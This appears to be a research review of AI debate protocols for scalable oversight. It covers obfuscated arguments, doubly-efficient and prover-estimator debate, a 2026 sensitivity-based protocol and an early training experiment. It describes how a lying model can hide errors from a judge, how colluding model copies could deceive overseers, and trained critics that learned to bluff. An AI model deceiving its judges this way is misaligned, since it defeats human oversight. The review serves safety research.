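Ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 assertions, one of which is false, and the liar doesn't need to know which. This is an obfuscated argument. The honest side knows that F is false, but at each of the ten splits it has to guess which half contains the error. On average it finds the error in one debate out of 1,024, and the liar wins the rest.

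A more concrete example involves RSA-2048, a very large number used as a challenge in cryptography. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but nobody knows a practical way to find its factors. A liar who says that it is prime can divide the possible factors into ranges and claim that none of the ranges contains one. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular argument would fool a judge, because the honest side could explain that mistakes in its own proof would be much easier to find. They saw nothing similar that would expose the liar in the physics arguments.

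The honest side cannot win just by insisting that there must be an error somewhere, since a liar could say the same about any long, correct argument. A judge who checks a few steps will probably find no errors whether or not the argument is flawed. In the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano examined, the two sides' largest disagreement about any of the smallest claims was between about 100% and 96% confidence. A judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater, and Barnes and Christiano thought this requirement was probably unreasonable.

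They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would be likely to find a flaw when the argument is wrong. This holds if the argument is short, or if it can be wrong only when many of its steps are wrong. The protocols theorists have designed since then rely on one of these two properties.

### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024; first released in 2023) keeps the argument short enough for the honest side to read all of it. Alice, who proposes the answer, writes out every step. Bob reads the steps and points to one he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. A liar gains nothing by hiding one error among 1,000 steps, because Bob can check them all.

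The main theoretical result of the 2018 debate proposal assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power, so an honest debater can find any error. In doubly-efficient debate, only the liar may have unlimited power. If a problem takes T steps to solve, the honest side needs time proportional to about T log T, and the number of human judgments doesn't grow with T.

But a person has to be able to check every step, and Bob has to predict accurately what that person would decide. The written argument can also become impractically long. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives the example of a model that writes a large change to a program. The model would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, including pieces nobody would have questioned.

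Brown-Cohen and colleagues also allow for people disagreeing with each other. In their example, a model reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn and has to exclude studies with clear flaws. Alice estimates that 75% of people would see a flaw in a particular study. If Bob objects, the judge asks a sample of people, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%.

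Many small errors in such estimates could add up, so the overall answer must not depend too heavily on any of them. An average meets this condition, but whether an odd or even number of people said yes does not, because one changed answer reverses the result. The required number of judgments grows with the square of K, a measure of this sensitivity. The number is constant for a given K, but even with K = 1, the constants in the published protocol imply about 20 million judgments per disputed step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose these constants to prove a theorem, and a computer-checked version of their proof uses different ones, so a practical version might need far fewer judgments.

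### Asking for probabilities instead of errors

Prover-estimator debate, from 2025, lets Bob express doubt without having to locate the error:

1. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into a few subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability of each possible combination of true and false subclaims.
3. Alice chooses one subclaim and states whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
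4. That subclaim becomes the new claim, and they repeat the process until a person can judge the claim directly.

Alice earns a reward when she correctly predicts the direction of an error in Bob's probabilities. The protocol checks his probabilities for consistency from one round to the next, and in the last round compares them with the human judgment.

Suppose Alice hides one error among 1,000 claims by splitting her argument into ten subclaims, then splitting each subclaim the same way twice more. In the first round, Bob can answer that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false and that each is equally likely to be it. He then gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true, but the overall claim no chance. To exploit this, Alice would have to know which subclaim is false, and she doesn't. If she picks a true one, Bob's probability is off by only 10 percentage points, and after three rounds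 by about 0.1 percentage points. In ordinary debate, a liar benefits when neither side can find the error, but here Bob wins.

A dishonest Bob could use the same tactic against a correct argument. If a conclusion depends on ten subclaims all being true, he can cast a little doubt on each and reject the conclusion. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* therefore requires correct arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong.

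A conclusion that needs all 1,000 of its subclaims to be true has ρ = 1,000. But suppose a conclusion depends on what most studies found, and two-thirds of them support it. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn it, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. To avoid accepting false answers, the protocol also rejects correct ones for which Alice knows only an unstable argument. Mathematical proofs are usually unstable in this sense, so the paper suggests checking them by computer and reserving debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the original definition of stability that had affected the main theorem.

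Under the guarantee, an honest prover can win against an estimator with unlimited computing power, but an honest estimator needs more computation than a dishonest prover. The required ratio of the estimator's computation to the prover's grows more than eightfold with each additional subclaim per round, and it also grows with the size of the problem and the precision required. The guarantee therefore does not cover debates in which a dishonest prover has a large enough advantage in computing power.

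The proof also constructs the honest estimator from repeated queries to the prover's own model. It doesn't cover the case where a developer uses an older, weaker model as the estimator. It shows that a good enough estimator exists but gives no practical way to build one, because each step of the construction requires the true answers.

### Making honesty the best strategy against any opponent

The protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, from October 2026, replaces Bob's probabilities with random sampling. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states whether each is true. If her argument is less stable than the rules allow, Bob points this out and she loses immediately. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that subclaim. A person judges the last subclaim.

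Suppose Alice says 66 of 99 papers support a claim, and the claim counts as true if a majority do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a one in four chance of finding a mistake. If she had said that only 50 papers support the claim, a single mistake would be enough to remove the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The rules prevent this by making her lose for relying on such a fragile argument.

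Bob only has to understand how the subclaims support the conclusion, calculate the probabilities and choose at random. He doesn't need to know which papers Alice is wrong about. If Alice is lying, each round leads to another false claim with probability at least 1/ρ, whatever she does and however much computing power she has, so after d rounds Bob catches her with probability at least 1/ρ^d.

With ρ = 4 and five rounds, Bob catches Alice once in 1,024 debates, so repeating the debate about 3,000 times gives him a 95% chance of catching her at least once. A random probe of the obfuscated argument has a similar success rate. But if Alice splits each claim into 99 papers or other subclaims, a five-round argument can contain about 9.5 billion final claims for the probe to choose from.

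An honest Alice wins every time if she can answer all the subclaims and knows a stable way to split them. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy, the best choice for each side whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, an honest estimator may have to adapt its strategy to the prover it faces, and the guarantee holds only on average over many questions.

The paper also proves that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgment as a black box, which it can query but not inspect. A checker who consults only a few judgments will usually miss some small set of them that, if changed, would reverse the conclusion. In the five-round example, being right 95% of the time requires at least 922 judgments, so a different protocol could not reduce the 3,000 by much more than two-thirds. This limit includes judgments that an honest Bob predicts for himself while searching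 for an error. Doubly-efficient debate can still work with very few real human judgments, because Bob does the searching.

| Protocol | Honest side's cost | Liar's allowed power | Judge's work | Key assumption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doubly-efficient debate | About T log T for a problem that takes T steps | Unlimited | A fixed number of judgments, or about K² if people disagree | Alice can write out the full argument in steps that a person could check |
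| Prover-estimator debate | Prover: answering the subclaims. Estimator: more computation than the prover | Estimator: unlimited. Prover: less than the honest estimator | A judgment at the end of each debate | The prover knows a stable argument, and the estimator adapts to the prover |
| October 2026 protocol | Alice: answering the subclaims. Bob: calculating probabilities, in about ρ^d debates | Unlimited | One judgment per debate | Alice knows a stable argument, and the final judgments are correct |

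### How much the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits that a judge has to read, each a single yes or no. Suppose a calculation has 1,024 simple logical operations. Alice writes down the result of each, and Bob writes down the position of one that he says is wrong. The judge reads ten bits for the position and three more for the disputed result and its two inputs, or 13 in all. A calculation with a million operations takes 23 bits, and one with a trillion takes 43.

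The judge can't read many fewer bits than this. If the answer depends on every bit of the input, the judge must query at least as many bits as it takes to specify one position in the input, which is about 20 for an input of a million bits. Letting the judge choose queries at random could save only about three.

The result assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, so an honest Bob always finds the error. It doesn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, and the protocol's designers list debaters with limited power as an open question. The result suggests that the main difficulty is finding the error, since a judge needs very little time to confirm one.

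### Doing without an opponent

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate assumes two equally capable models, at least one of which tells the truth. Doubly-efficient debate does not assume equal ability, but every debate protocol needs an honest side. If two copies of a model cooperate to deceive the judge, none of the guarantees apply.

In an interactive proof, a single untrusted model answers questions from a much weaker verifier. One method works for calculations that give the same result even if a small share of the human judgments in them are wrong. If the result can survive errors in up to 1% of the judgments, the verifier needs to check on the order of 100 of them. Some versions work even if the model has unlimited computing power, but the version with the fewest checks works only if that power is realistically limited, so a liar with enough computing power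 could in theory defeat it.

This approach needs the same kind of robustness as the later debate protocols. An earlier proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan shows that interactive proofs are not efficient for some calculations that use human judgments. If the result depends on all of the judgments being right, the verifier has to check them all. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* points out that the calculation also has to be fixed in advance. In a debate, Alice can decide how to support each claim as she goes along.

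### From proofs to language models

When a human judges the final claim, the verdict depends on something the models don't control, but the human judgment has to be extremely reliable. In the five-round example, Bob catches a lying Alice only about three times in 3,000 debates. If people wrongly reject 1% of true claims, an honest Alice loses about 30 of the same number, so a developer couldn't tell a liar's record from an honest one. With two rounds, a liar loses at least one debate in 16, which is well above a 1% error rate. Developers could also ask several people about each final claim, although this wouldn't correct mistakes that most people make.

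The theory also assumes that everyone agrees on how the subclaims support the main claim. For the 99 papers, the rule is a majority vote, but someone still has to decide which papers to count and whether a majority should settle the question. In the 2019 debates, Barnes and colleagues found that dishonest debaters often broke a problem down in a misleading way and then made claims that were each true. Checking each claim would not expose such an argument, so a stronger liar could still benefit from being better at framing a question, even if extra computing power gives it no way to defend a false step.

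The October 2026 protocol looks the most promising in theory for a developer who wants an older, trusted model to check a newer one. The older model would play Bob, who doesn't have to find the error or match Alice's knowledge. But it would still have to notice when Alice's subclaims don't support her conclusion, unless a person can check that.

Even if honest play wins in theory, training may not lead models to it. Under simpler rules, the critics that Kenton and colleagues trained in 2026 learned to quibble and bluff. A dominant strategy should be easier to learn, because it stays the best way to play whatever the opponent does. For prover-estimator debate, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* recommends updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover, so that the prover always faces an opponent that has adapted to it. In both protocols, unstable arguments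 make training slower. If a lie is exposed once in 1,024 debates, a model goes through about a thousand debates, on average, before it is punished for lying.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) made the first attempt to train language models with prover-estimator debate. They used questions about long reading passages and started with two copies of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). More capable models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, replaced the human judge. The researchers trained the estimator to give accurate probabilities and rewarded the prover for finding the estimator's errors and for reaching correct answers.

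Neither model clearly improved. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. Results with models of 3 billion and 8 billion parameters were similar. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% throughout, even though it could read the passage.

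Guan and Hou conclude that the protocol's incentives don't match what models learn in training, and that small models are not the only reason for the failure. Their experiment doesn't establish this. They ran at most 100 rounds of training with the smallest model and updated the prover only every fifth round, so it had at most about 20 updates, which alone could explain why its behaviour hardly changed. A prover that cannot break a claim into relevant subclaims also doesn't meet the theory's conditions.

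The debates were too short for a liar to hide an error in a long argument, and the researchers did not test obfuscated arguments or models of unequal strength. They recommend first making sure the judge's verdicts are consistent and training the estimator on its own until its probabilities are accurate. They would then train both models together and test whether the prover can get away with hidden errors.
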